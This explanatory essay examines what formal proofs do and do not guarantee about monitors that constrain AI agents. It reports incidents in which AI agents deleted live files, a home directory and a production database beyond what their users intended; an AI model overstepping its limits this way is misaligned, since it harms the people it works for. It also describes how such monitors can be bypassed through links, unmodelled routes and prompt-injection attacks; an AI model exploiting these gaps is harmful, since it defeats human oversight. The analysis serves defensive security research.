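# What formal verification does and does not show about the security of AI research prototypes

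## What does it mean to say that a system has been formally verified?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical logic, with a computer checking each step, to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. Since the late 2000s, researchers have applied it to operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and parts of web browsers. More recently they have applied it to the software around AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and ordinary code carries them out. Nobody knows how to prove much about the choices of a large AI model, but a proof about the ordinary code can hold whatever the model chooses. In *Containment Verification* (2026), for instance, Moon and Varshney treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and prove that the framework around it keeps to a fixed policy.

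Papers on formally verified systems often use the words "verified" and "guaranteed". Both are accurate in a technical sense narrower than the everyday one, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system. A toy example shows most of the difference.

### A guard for one folder

Suppose an AI agent tidies up a computer, and the owner wants it to delete files only inside a folder named /work. The owner puts a small program, the guard, between the agent and the operating system. The agent sends the guard a path, the text that gives a file's location, such as /work/draft.txt. If the text begins with /work, the guard passes the request on. Otherwise, it blocks the request. Security engineers call this kind of component a reference monitor, meaning that it checks every requested action against a policy before the action is carried out.

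Verifying the guard starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the guard must or must not do. Here, the specification could be that every path the guard passes on begins with /work. The next step is a formal model, a mathematical description of the program, the machine and the attacker. In this model, a path is a finite string of characters, and the guard keeps a list L of the paths it has passed on, which starts empty. When a request p arrives, the guard adds p to L if p begins with /work and otherwise leaves L unchanged. The model represents the agent only as a sequence of requests, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and assumes nothing about them.

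The theorem is that after any sequence of requests, every string in L begins with /work. L starts empty, so at first it contains no string that could violate this property. Now suppose that the property holds when a request arrives. If the request begins with /work, the new list contains the old strings and one more, all of which begin with /work. Otherwise, the list does not change. The property therefore holds after any number of requests. Many much longer proofs about software work the same way, by showing that a property is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

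This theorem already gives more than testing could, because it covers infinitely many request sequences and holds however clever or hostile the agent is. But like every such result, it is conditional. It shows that if the assumptions hold, then this model has this property. In a set of lecture slides, Sergey defines a proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows validly from earlier statements. Once somebody has proved a statement, nobody needs to take it on trust, but they still need to take the assumptions on trust.

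### What a proof checker checks

For a guard this small, a reader can follow the proof by eye. Proofs about real software run to many thousands of lines, so people write them in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. Five tools come up repeatedly in this field. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), describes it as an open-source programming language and proof assistant, a program in which people develop proofs and have them checked. Rocq, formerly named Coq, is a proof assistant for mathematical theorems and software specifications. Isabelle is a proof assistant that can work with various logics. Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes specifications alongside the code and a built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. SPARK is a subset of the Ada programming language for high-integrity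 software. According to AdaCore's user guide, its prover, GNATprove, can handle some units of a program while ordinary tests cover the others.

A checker can be trustworthy even when the proof is far too long to read. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks proofs. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, ran several independent checkers and certified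 that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

Calling a system formally verified implies both that a statement about it has been proved and that the statement is the one somebody intended. A machine can check only the first, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out for Lean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, when the formula means something else. For the real hypothesis, mathematicians had long agreed on the statement, and Mathlib's maintainers had already checked a translation of it into Lean. A guard for an AI agent has no comparable agreed and checked statement, and whoever builds the guard usually also writes the statement it has to satisfy.

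Lean's home page advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness" in mathematics, software and hardware. The reference manual's strictest procedure builds the proof in a sandbox and runs several separately written kernels on it, but the manual lists assumptions that remain even then. These include that the logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the theorem statement contains no human error. For software, the theorem statement probably deserves the most suspicion, because every Lean user exercises the logic and the kernels, whereas only the authors and a few readers may ever examine a particular theorem statement closely.

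"Verified" also doesn't specify how much has been proved. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* grades programs from Stone to Platinum. A program at Stone level has only passed a check that it is valid SPARK, and it may still fail when it runs.

### Strings and files

The theorem about the guard concerns strings, but the computer's owner cares about files. The model does not include the operating system, which connects the two.

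The first example is a simple mistake in the specification. The owner wanted the guard to allow only paths inside the /work folder, but wrote the condition as "begins with these five characters". The string /workshop/accounts.xlsx meets that condition, so the guard passes it on and a file in a different folder is deleted, even though the theorem is still true. Requiring /work/ with a final slash fixes this, but /work/../home/thesis.txt still gets through, because two dots stand for the folder above.

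Links are harder to handle. A link is an entry in the file system that looks like an ordinary file or folder but points somewhere else. Suppose /work/old is a link to /home. A request to delete /work/old/thesis.txt satisfies the rule about strings, but the operating system follows the link and deletes /home/thesis.txt.

Both mistakes occur in real software. In July 2025 the vulnerability database OSV published two advisories on a file server for AI agents, one of the reference implementations of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. The server could give access to files outside an allowed folder if their paths began with the same characters as the folder's path (OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025)), and it could also follow links out of allowed folders (OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025)). Newer versions fix both faults. The server had not been formally verified,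 but a theorem like the one above would not have exposed either fault.

In September 2026, links caused damage on a larger scale. A developer had asked an AI coding agent to rebuild a test copy of a project and leave the live files alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which draws on the developer's since-deleted Reddit post. The test copy contained 614 junctions, a type of Windows link, that pointed to the live files. The agent's cleanup script followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The script had a safeguard, but accounts differ on why it failed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it protected the junctions but not the folders nested below them. Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that it checked for symbolic links, which are a different type of link from junctions.

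A better proof could partly deal with this. Let resolve(p) be the file that the path p actually reaches, let W be the set of files that are really in /work, and require that resolve(p) ∈ W for every p that the guard passes on. The guard must now look up where each path leads before passing it on. The new theorem is much closer to what the owner wanted, but it is still about a mathematical function, resolve, and the proof must assume that this function matches the operating system's behaviour at the moment of deletion. If another program swaps a folder for a link just after the guard has looked, a file outside /work can be deleted even though the theorem holds.

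### What else has to be right

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. A fault in it can void the guarantee. The name is slightly misleading, because there may be no good grounds for trusting these parts. For the guard, they include the operating system's handling of paths, the compiler, the processor and memory, and the proof checker. They also include the specification, which newcomers often overlook. *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017), a talk from the processor designer Arm, focuses on this need to trust the specification.

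A system also needs interface code, which papers often call a shim or wrapper, to receive the agent's message, extract the path, call the guard, read the answer and ask the operating system to act. The guard's "no" is useless if the next line of that code deletes the file anyway. According to *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* in Tom's Hardware, the developer Sebastien Guillemot ran into a similar problem in August 2026. An AI agent was testing a check on dangerous deletions, and the check correctly flagged the home directory. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and so deleted the directory.

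The guard also gives no protection if the agent has another way to delete things. Moon and Varshney use the term "effect exclusivity" for the assumption that every action with outside consequences passes through the verified interface. At the software company PocketOS, an agent destroyed a production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider, using an access token with far broader permissions than its purpose required (Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*). A guard on file paths would not have stopped the call, because there was no file path to check.

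The threat model defines what the attacker can see and do. The toy theorem has an unwritten threat model, in which the attacker can send any strings in any order and do nothing else. An agent that can create links inside /work or use a command line can already do more than this model allows. Theorems are easier to prove against weaker attackers. In *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) see this as a moral hazard, since authors can make a proof work simply by reducing what the attacker can do.

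The computer's owner wants end-to-end security, not a theorem about strings. End-to-end security is the ability of the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, to withstand attacks.

### A proof is about a model, security is about the world

Murray and van Oorschot explain why no proof can supply end-to-end security on its own. They define a proof as a mechanised, logically sound deductive argument, applied to a formal model, that establishes properties of the model. A deductive statement follows from axioms by rules of logic, and its subject is an abstraction. The claim that a real system is secure is of another kind. They call it inductive, meaning empirical: it rests on observation, and a new observation can overturn it. (The mathematical induction in the guard's proof is something else, and entirely deductive.)

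A proof alone therefore cannot establish that a deployed system is secure. Even a successful attack on the deployed system, however, cannot refute a sound proof. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them. Models of computers usually assume that only a write to a cell changes that cell. A successful row-hammer attack on a verified system shows that this assumption is false of the hardware, but the theorem about the model remains true.

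Their second example needs only a line of the programming language C:

`if (i < ARRAY_LEN) { r = a[i]; }`

Suppose a line of a program reads entry i of an array a into a variable r only if i is within bounds. One could model the processor's data cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, and prove that this line can disturb only the parts of the cache that belong to i, r and the array. Before January 2018, it would have seemed safe to assume that the same was true of real processors. The Spectre attack then showed that many processors fetch a[i] before they know whether i is within bounds. When i is out of bounds, this disturbs other parts of the cache. A better model can include this behaviour, but processors may have other features that it also leaves out.

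Whether a system counts as "secure" depends, then, on what the word means, and Murray and van Oorschot set out three definitions:

1. The system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period.
2. The system withstands all possible attacks.
3. The system withstands all attacks that are feasible for attackers with specified powers of computation and observation.

The guard could be secure for years under definition 1 by luck, if no agent asked for a path that runs through a link. It cannot be secure under definition 2. Definition 3 suits theorems because a model can specify the attacker's powers, and many academics favour it. The toy guard meets definition 3 if the attacker can only send strings, the folder contains no links, and the other gaps are closed.

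The two authors suspect that non-experts assume definition 2. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the seL4 project's own page explains that its proofs do not guarantee this. Experts also find it hard to understand exactly what has been proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told them that it took about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

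In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, objects that proving AI systems safe relative to a model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend the time on the threats directly. The objection is fair, but moving a problem can be worth the effort. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind the seL4 proof, as explaining that it takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves reviewers to study what remains. Similarly, a reviewer of the guard can stop worrying about odd sequences of requests and look for links instead.

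### Claims about models, code and systems

Papers on verified systems often make claims of quite different scope within a few lines. A model-level claim is about an abstract design, for example, that L never contains a string outside the rule in the mathematical description of the guard. A code-level claim is about the program that runs. To extend a claim from the model to the code, researchers commonly prove a refinement, which means that each step of the program matches a permitted step of the abstract model. Without that proof, the Python code may be wrong even if the design it was written from is right. A system-level claim is about the deployed system and its surroundings, for example, that the agent cannot destroy files outside /work.

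Even a code-level proof does not cover the machine itself. Murray and van Oorschot count proofs about compiled programs, down to individual processor instructions, as proofs about models, because the description of the instructions is also an idealisation. The Hypothesis maintainer's talk separates properties, specification, implementation and reality, and describes the gap between each and the next as a substantial difficulty. The claim "we prove that the agent cannot delete files outside /work" skips over all of these gaps, since it is about files on a disk, while the proof may be about a model.

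### Why a prototype's authors prove only a part

Most of the AI systems discussed here are research prototypes, built to demonstrate an idea, without the features, hardening or maintenance of a product. Their authors typically prove properties of a verified core, the part whose code or design the machine-checked proof covers, and either test the rest or assume it is correct.

There are decent reasons to verify only part of a prototype. According to Murray and van Oorschot, one theorem about information flow in seL4 took 3.5 person-years, and seL4 is a small kernel by the standards of operating systems. Changing one line of code can also invalidate large parts of a proof, which is a problem for a prototype whose design is still changing. If the idea under test is that a guard can enforce a policy no matter what the AI model requests, then a proof about the guard is the relevant evidence, and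 a proof about the program's settings menu would add little. Murray and van Oorschot also discuss the view that much of the benefit of a proof comes from the close study of the system that it requires. If so, even an unfinished proof provides some of that benefit.

Proofs may be getting easier to produce. Moon and Varshney used AI models to generate the specification, formal model and proof for their framework because manual proof work has limited how much can be verified. Easier proofs should allow larger verified cores, but they don't determine what belongs in the specification or whether the folder on a particular computer contains a link.

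## What is proved, and what is trusted, in verified AI agent prototypes?

The guard for one folder had one rule and a proof a few lines long. In 2026, several researchers published prototypes that apply the same kind of argument to general software for running AI agents. Their papers use similar words to describe very different amounts of proof. Two of the prototypes, Containment Verification and Agenra, come with machine-checked proofs about executable code, and their papers give enough detail to trace a request from the AI model to its effect on the world.

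### An AI model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney built Containment Verification around PocketFlow, an existing framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of nodes joined by labelled arrows. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the framework follows the arrow labelled with that action. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain a similar dispatch loop, so PocketFlow is a reasonable first case.

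The proof represents the AI model as a Dafny method with no body. The method's declaration states only that it returns a value of type Action, so the proof must hold for every value of that type. Specialists call such a method a havoc oracle.

The policy's three rules let the agent read only paths under a configured workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a set number of steps. When an action would break a rule, the framework emits an event that has no effect.

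The proof compares two machines. The abstract machine is a compact description of permitted behaviour, and the concrete machine is closer to the program. At each step a machine receives an action, emits an event such as a file read, and moves to a new state. Write m ~ c if the abstract state m corresponds to the concrete state c. Let P be the policy for the abstract machine and Q the policy for the concrete one, where each policy can look at the old state, the action, the event and the new state. The concrete machine refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

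- R1: The machines start in corresponding states, so m₀ ~ c₀.
- R2: Suppose that m ~ c, and that the concrete machine can respond to an action a by emitting an event f and moving to c′. Then the abstract machine can respond to the same action by emitting an event e that corresponds to f and moving to a state m′ with m′ ~ c′.
- R3: Whenever two steps match in this way, P(m, a, e, m′) implies Q(c, a, f, c′).

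The soundness theorem has one more premise, which is that the abstract machine satisfies P at every step for every sequence of actions. Together, the premises imply that the concrete machine satisfies Q at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

The proof starts from any run of the concrete machine, with actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. By R1, the two machines start in corresponding states. By R2, the abstract machine can match the first step using a₁ and end in a corresponding state, so it can match the second step using a₂, and so on. This gives an abstract run with the same actions. Every step of that run obeys P, so by R3 every step of the concrete run obeys Q.

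Almost nothing in this argument is specific to PocketFlow. The hard part is showing that the premises hold for a particular system, which Dafny checks. The proof fills six Dafny modules, but the paper doesn't give their line counts. Moon and Varshney ran their pipeline of AI models four times on two example agents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the units of text that AI models process), and Dafny then took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's graph.

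A further layer, an executable Dafny program, refines the concrete machine, and Dafny's compiler translates that program into Python. The proof therefore covers a Dafny version of the dispatch loop, not the Python that PocketFlow's developer wrote.

### Where "universal" stops applying

Moon and Varshney's guarantee, which they call universal, holds for all sequences of Action values, but the theorem is about the events of a mathematical machine. To extend it to the deployed system, a corollary adds a premise called effect exclusivity, which Dafny does not check. The premise is that every externally visible effect of the running system corresponds to some event of the concrete machine.

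Suppose the AI model produces text asking to read notes.txt. A parser turns the text into an Action value. No proof covers the parser, but many of its mistakes don't break the guarantee, which holds for every Action value, including a wrong one. The compiled dispatch loop then compares the action with the policy and emits either a read event or an event with no effect. The universal guarantee covers only this step, from the Action value to the event. After a read event, ordinary Python code and the operating system must open the file that the event describes and do nothing else.

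Even between those two points, the policy is narrower than it sounds. The final lemma requires each recorded read path to satisfy `StartsWith` for the workspace folder, the same string test that the toy guard used. The surrounding code must therefore handle similarly named folders and links. The tool rule requires each recorded tool call to be on the allowlist but does not limit what an allowed tool does when it runs. Moon and Varshney point out that if the interface offers a general shell command, the guarantee shows little more than that the agent used the shell.

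A deployed system could still fail if the refinement proof fails, an effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy omits something its author intended. Dafny can detect only the first of these problems.

The trusted base is larger than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. It contains the concrete policy, the definitions of which states and events correspond, the parser, the interface code that supplies actions, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the assumption of effect exclusivity. The theorem also does not cover concurrency, timing, hardware faults, or any network or file access that the surrounding process has. As the paper puts it, the theorem establishes safety relative to the state machine, "not relative to the running Python".

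Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler but weak evidence about effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypassed the loop would leave no record.

The two authors also rank safety methods by the strongest guarantee each can give. They place tests and monitoring of AI models at the bottom, training methods above them, and containment verification alone at the top. The ranking compares how many situations a guarantee covers, which is only part of what a buyer would want to know. Containment verification covers every sequence of actions but can express only rules about actions. The authors acknowledge that it cannot show whether the agent tells its user the truth.

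### Permissions that run out

The rules for PocketFlow treat most requests the same way, regardless of how many came before. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) covers permissions that an agent can use up, such as permission to send one email, and what happens when someone later edits the list of permissions.

Widening one permission in a policy can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose a task involves deleting two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists a permission to delete B once, followed by a permission to delete A once, and the monitor counts each call against the first unused permission that covers it. An agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and no remaining permission covers B. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy forbade.

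Agenra can certify that an edit preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. The simplest kind of edit raises some of the limits. The proof for this kind shows that every permission always has at least as much left in the new list as in the old one. This is true at the start. Each call uses one unit of the first permission that fits it and has any left. Suppose the claim is true when a call arrives, and the call uses permission j in the old list. Permission j also fits the call in the new list and has something left there, so in the new list the call uses either j or some earlier permission k. If it uses j, both lists lose one unit at j and the claim stays true. If it uses k, the old list must already have had zero left at k. The new list has at least zero left at k after the call, so the claim still holds. Any sequence of calls that succeeds under the old list therefore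 succeeds under the new one, whatever its length.

Lean checks this argument, along with similar ones for adding permissions at the end and for swapping permissions that never apply to the same request. For other edits with finite limits, Python code generates a candidate correspondence between the old and new counters, and Lean checks whether it still holds after every possible charge. A faulty correspondence can therefore prevent an edit from getting a certificate, but it cannot lead to a false certificate.

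### From Python to Lean and back

Agenra's monitor runs in two languages. Take an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The call that sends the email passes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes Send(body = s, recipient = a). Here s and a are handles, which are opaque names for values that earlier calls produced.
2. Python maps the handles to internal identifiers and passes the call to a separate, continuously running Lean process.
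3. Lean retrieves the stored values. It checks that the body carries the label Public and came from the tool that removes private fields, and that the recipient is the address that a designated directory lookup returned. It also checks that the user's permissions and the application's own list both have a send left.
4. If every check passes, Lean deducts the send from both lists. If the application requires a person to approve the exact call, Lean uses up that approval too.
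5. Python runs the mail tool. If the tool fails, the deduction stands.
6. Python reports the result to Lean, which stores it with its label and its history, and Python then gives the agent a new handle.

Shivakumar and colleagues have proved theorems about the functions that Lean runs in steps 3 and 4. These theorems apply to the core's code itself, which avoids the common weakness of proving one program correct and running another. They proved, for example, that if a rule requires an argument to come from a particular tool, every call the core accepts satisfies that rule. Other proofs cover how the core chooses which permission to charge, records an address from a lookup, and prevents anyone from using an approval twice. An automated audit rejects unfinished proofs and extra axioms. Some of their theorems, however, are about companion models rather than the functions that run.

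Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 depend largely on unverified Python code. This code translates the written policy into the form that Lean enforces, tracks which handle stands for which value, carries messages, and must run exactly the call that Lean approved. The paper notes that an agent framework must also respect a refusal. A framework that logs the refusal as an error and runs the tool anyway defeats the monitor, much as a stray line of interface code could defeat the toy guard. The paper's table of claims includes the warning that "none verifies the complete integration".

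Whoever installs Agenra must also supply true information. Step 3 relies on the body's label, which is Public because the application declares that the tool removes private fields. If the tool leaves a private field in, the label is still Public. The application must also declare every effect of every tool. In one test, a tool deleted more than its declaration stated, and the monitor allowed the undeclared deletion. The scanners, human reviewers, directory and policy must also be right. An early version of the email policy lacked a rule about the source of the message body.

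Two more assumptions limit the guarantee. The proofs cover one call at a time and depend on a software lock to keep calls from overlapping. The boundary that protects the monitor relies on object identity within a single Python process, and the authors state that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent with a tool that runs Python inside that process would have powers that the threat model rules out.

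### What the 51 revisions tested

To test how useful the certificates are, Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions of a policy. They took all 24 orderings of a list of four permissions, then added edits that appended or removed permissions or changed limits, resources, arguments and lookups. A separately written program explored every possible sequence of calls and found that 21 revisions preserved everything the old policy allowed, while 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21, 16 by recognising a safe kind of edit and 5 by checking a proposed correspondence between counters. It certified none of the other 30, and for each one the researchers replayed a task that the revision had broken.

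The theorem implies that there will be no false certificates if the Python translation and the other trusted parts work, and the experiment found none. A certificate for any of the 30 would have exposed a fault in those parts, so the experiment tests what the proof leaves out. The other 21 all received certificates, which the theorem does not guarantee for harmless edits. Because the authors wrote the revisions themselves, this result is only weak evidence about edits in general, and they do not present it as evidence of completeness or as a representative sample.

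A certificate also does not show whether the new policy is safe. Two of the certified revisions widened the set of objects a permission covered, and both allowed actions that a separate safety specification forbade. In the email task, raising the limit from one send to two is certified because everything that worked before still works, but the agent can now send a second email if a reviewer approves it.

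Agenra checks safety with a different tool, which searches all sequences of events up to a chosen length. A Lean proof shows that this search misses nothing in the model that the application supplies. In the email task, with a limit of one send, the search found no violation in sequences of up to eight events. With a limit of two, it found the second email. Going from six events to eight increased the search from 66,575 states to about 12.3 million, and the running time from under a second to more than two and a half minutes, so the method suits only short tasks.

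One revision came from a real program, the open-source app builder Dyad, which raised its free allowance for an AI agent from five messages to ten in April 2026. Agenra certified the change. The researchers then ran Dyad's own code for counting messages and found two differences from their model that the proof would not have revealed. Dyad gives the allowance back when a message fails and resets it after a time, and the model does neither. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

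The researchers also tested attacks on live agents. Across 20 attempts with fixed attacks, an unguarded agent based on the AI model Qwen sent the private report 15 times, and one based on Hermes sent it once. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, as did a guard the researchers had written by hand, without proofs. The attacks still disrupted legitimate work. With either guard, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of 20 tasks and the Hermes agent 10 of 20. In trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, the attacks failed even without a guard, so those trials could not show any benefit from one. In a separate comparison, Agenra and a hand-written version on the policy engine of CaMeL, another agent-security design, both matched the required decisions in all 384 test cases.

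These results suggest that Agenra works with only a modest slowdown. Test workflows of three to five calls took at most about twice as long with the Lean core as with an equivalent Python monitor. The results do not show that Agenra's proofs prevent attacks that careful unproved code would miss. The proofs should matter most for sequences of calls that nobody thought to test, and an experiment with a fixed set of attacks is poorly suited to finding such sequences.

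### A large proof about a model

Agenra's proofs are about functions that run. A much larger set of proofs can still be further from the running system. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports about 12,000 lines of Rocq for the workflow system Mashin, with 454 theorems in 36 modules and no unfinished proofs.

The central property, gov_safe, concerns programs that may run forever. Each program has a flag that starts as false. A governance check sets the flag to true, and the program may read from or write to the outside world only while the flag is true. McCann proves that every program has this property when Mashin's governance operator interprets the program.

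The property gov_safe is weaker than its name suggests. In the printed definition, a check sets the flag to true even if the result is a refusal, and nothing sets it back to false. A program could therefore make one check, ignore the refusal, write files forever and still satisfy gov_safe. The governance operator is much stricter, because it runs four checks before each action and never proceeds if they fail. However, that strictness comes from the operator's definition and does not follow from gov_safe. A separate theorem, about a more detailed specification of the interpreter, establishes that a refused action causes no input or output.

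All these theorems concern a model. The real system runs on BEAM, the virtual machine for the programming languages Erlang and Elixir, and McCann uses testing to check that it matches the model. A 148-line interpreter reimplements the Rocq specification in the language of the runtime, and a test program compares the interpreter's decisions with the runtime's on random inputs. The decisions differed on the 188th input because one part of the runtime required a permission name that another part had never defined, so the runtime refused a command that the specification allowed. After the repair, more than 70,000 random inputs produced no differences.

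The paper gives two accounts of what these tests covered. According to the abstract and main text, they compared the specification with the running system, but according to the limitations section, they compared the Rocq model with a reference interpreter and "not the BEAM runtime directly". The fault on the 188th input was in the runtime's own list of permissions, which suggests that the first account is correct. The paper should state which one is, because the answer affects how far a reader can trust the deployed code.

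McCann overstates the strength of this testing by describing it as the standard of evidence used for the seL4 kernel. For seL4, testing against a specification was an intermediate step on the way to full verification, as McCann notes in the paper's survey of related work.

### Proofs in prose

Three other prototypes rely on arguments that no one has run through a proof checker. The arguments may still be correct, but they do not count as formal verification as this field uses the term.

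In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that requires an agent to express each action as structured data. A translator turns the data into a logical formula, and Z3, an automatic solver, checks whether the current state, the action and the safety rules can all be true together. If they cannot, the framework blocks the action. In one scenario, an agent with a transfer limit of 500 tried to evade it by splitting a payment into small parts. The state includes the running total, so the first part that would take the total above 500 contradicts the rules. In tests of this scenario with five AI models, the framework blocked every attack and caused no false alarms, although the authors present the experiments as illustrations, not as a benchmark.

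Here a computer checks individual actions, while the general theorem, that the rules hold after every action, has a proof in prose. Like the proof about the toy guard, this proof goes step by step from one safe state to the next. It assumes that the structured data faithfully describes what the action will do, that the agent cannot alter the rules, and that no action avoids the monitor. These assumptions also have to fill a gap in the reasoning. When Z3 finds that the formula can be true, it has found at least one outcome that respects the rules. The real outcome is sure to respect them only if the formula determines that outcome completely. It does in the transfer example, where the new total is the old total plus the payment. For a tool with less predictable results, it would be safer to use Z3 to check whether any outcome could break the rules, and to block the action if one could.

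Wu and colleagues' framework shows that an action breaks none of the written rules. Its main limit, which they acknowledge, is that an agent can exploit any gaps in those rules.

In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) presents PunkGo, which is meant to give people a complete, tamper-evident record of what AI agents do on their computers. Zhang describes PunkGo as having a "verified kernel" but assumes that the kernel's code correctly implements the design, and leaves machine-checked verification for future work. The paper supports PunkGo's five main properties with proof sketches and small tests. The test of whether agents stay within their permissions consisted of seven access attempts.

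PunkGo's claim to completeness also depends on agents reporting their actions fully and truthfully. Agents run commands themselves and report the results to the kernel, which checks the format of each report but not whether it is true. The five properties cover only the actions that agents submit, so an agent could delete a file and report nothing without violating any of them. The deletion would be missing from the record, even if nobody could alter the record unnoticed.

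*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security layer that an agent must pass through to reach its AI model, tools and storage. The paper states properties for each part of the design, argues for them in prose and leaves mechanical proofs to later papers. Two of the design's filters are language models. One screens incoming text for attempts to manipulate the agent, and the other can judge whether an ambiguous action fits the user's goal. The published list of trusted components does not name these filters, but it includes the local security kernel, which hosts the security modules, so the filters appear to belong to the trusted base. This is awkward because the approach is meant to avoid relying on a language model's judgement.

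Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that the first filter misses, and include a second safeguard. Before a tool starts, their layer gives the Linux kernel a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, and any program the tool starts inherits the same limits. A filter error should not be able to extend this list beyond the agent's signed permissions. The protection is therefore strongest where it depends on ordinary code, but even for that part the paper gives an argument rather than a machine-checked proof.

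| Prototype | What the authors prove or argue | Level of claim | What they trust or only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment Verification, Moon and Varshney | Machine-checked in Dafny: the dispatch loop emits only events that the policy permits, for any actions | Model, and Dafny code | Trust: policy, parser, interface code, Dafny and its compiler, effect exclusivity. Test: compiled Python |
| Agenra, Shivakumar and colleagues | Machine-checked in Lean: rules about the origin of arguments, choice of permissions, single use of approvals, certified revisions | Lean code that runs, and some companion models | Trust: Python translation and handles, tool declarations, labels, scanners, one call at a time. Test: agreement with real tools |
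| Mashin, McCann | Machine-checked in Rocq: governed programs satisfy gov_safe | Model | Trust: Rocq and its libraries, absence of hidden effects. Test: agreement between specification and runtime, or a reference interpreter |
| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail, Wu and colleagues | Prose proof: the rules hold after every action. Z3 checks each action | Model | Trust: faithful description of actions, the rules, Z3, complete mediation |
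| PunkGo, Zhang | Proof sketches of five properties | Model | Trust: kernel code, hardware, hash function, agents' reports. Test: small scenarios for each property |
| AgentKernel, Zou and colleagues | Prose arguments for properties of each part | Model | Trust: identity registry, security kernel (apparently with its language-model filters), adapters, Linux enforcement, cryptography |

### The assumption they share

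Every design in the table needs some form of effect exclusivity, usually under another name. McCann assumes there are no hidden effects. Wu and colleagues exclude from their threat model any agent that can bypass the monitor, and Shivakumar and colleagues assume that all relevant messages and changes pass through the modelled interface. PunkGo depends on agents reporting everything they do. Zou and colleagues claim that agents cannot bypass their boundary "by construction", but later say that whoever deploys the system is responsible for ensuring there are no other routes.

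A proof about the monitor cannot establish this assumption, because the formal model leaves out other routes to the outside world. Somebody has to find and close them. An agent may still hold a password or an access token, as PocketOS's agent did when it destroyed a database, or have a tool that can open its own network connection. The assumption can also become false after the proof is finished if a user connects another tool, even if the verified code stays the same.

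Moon and Varshney recommend running the whole framework inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach even if it avoids the monitor. This is sensible, but it makes part of the security argument depend on software that nobody has formally verified. Common sandboxes such as Docker depend on the Linux kernel. In April 2026, security researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the kernel for nearly a decade and could give an ordinary program full control of the machine.

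## Where have faults been found in software that was formally verified?

The AI agent prototypes are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from older verified software that researchers have searched for faults: replicated databases, cryptographic libraries and a compression program. None of these programs controls an AI agent, but like the prototypes, they use unproved interface code to connect a verified core to the rest of the world.

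### Sixteen faults around three proved protocols

Some databases keep copies of the same data on several servers so the service keeps running when one crashes. The servers have to agree on the order of operations even though messages can arrive late, twice or never. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for reaching agreement, so these protocols are good candidates for proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes. IronFleet has a Dafny proof of the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi has a Rocq proof of the Raft protocol. Chapar, also proved in Rocq, is a data store with a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, which means roughly that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

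The researchers read the code and specifications and listed the assumptions each system relied on. They tested the running servers with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program unusual or malformed inputs. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and made calls to the operating system fail. They also checked each system for faults they had found in the others and for known faults from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months and specifically included the protocols.

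They found 16 faults: eleven in interface code, two in specifications and three in verification tools. They found none in the protocols.

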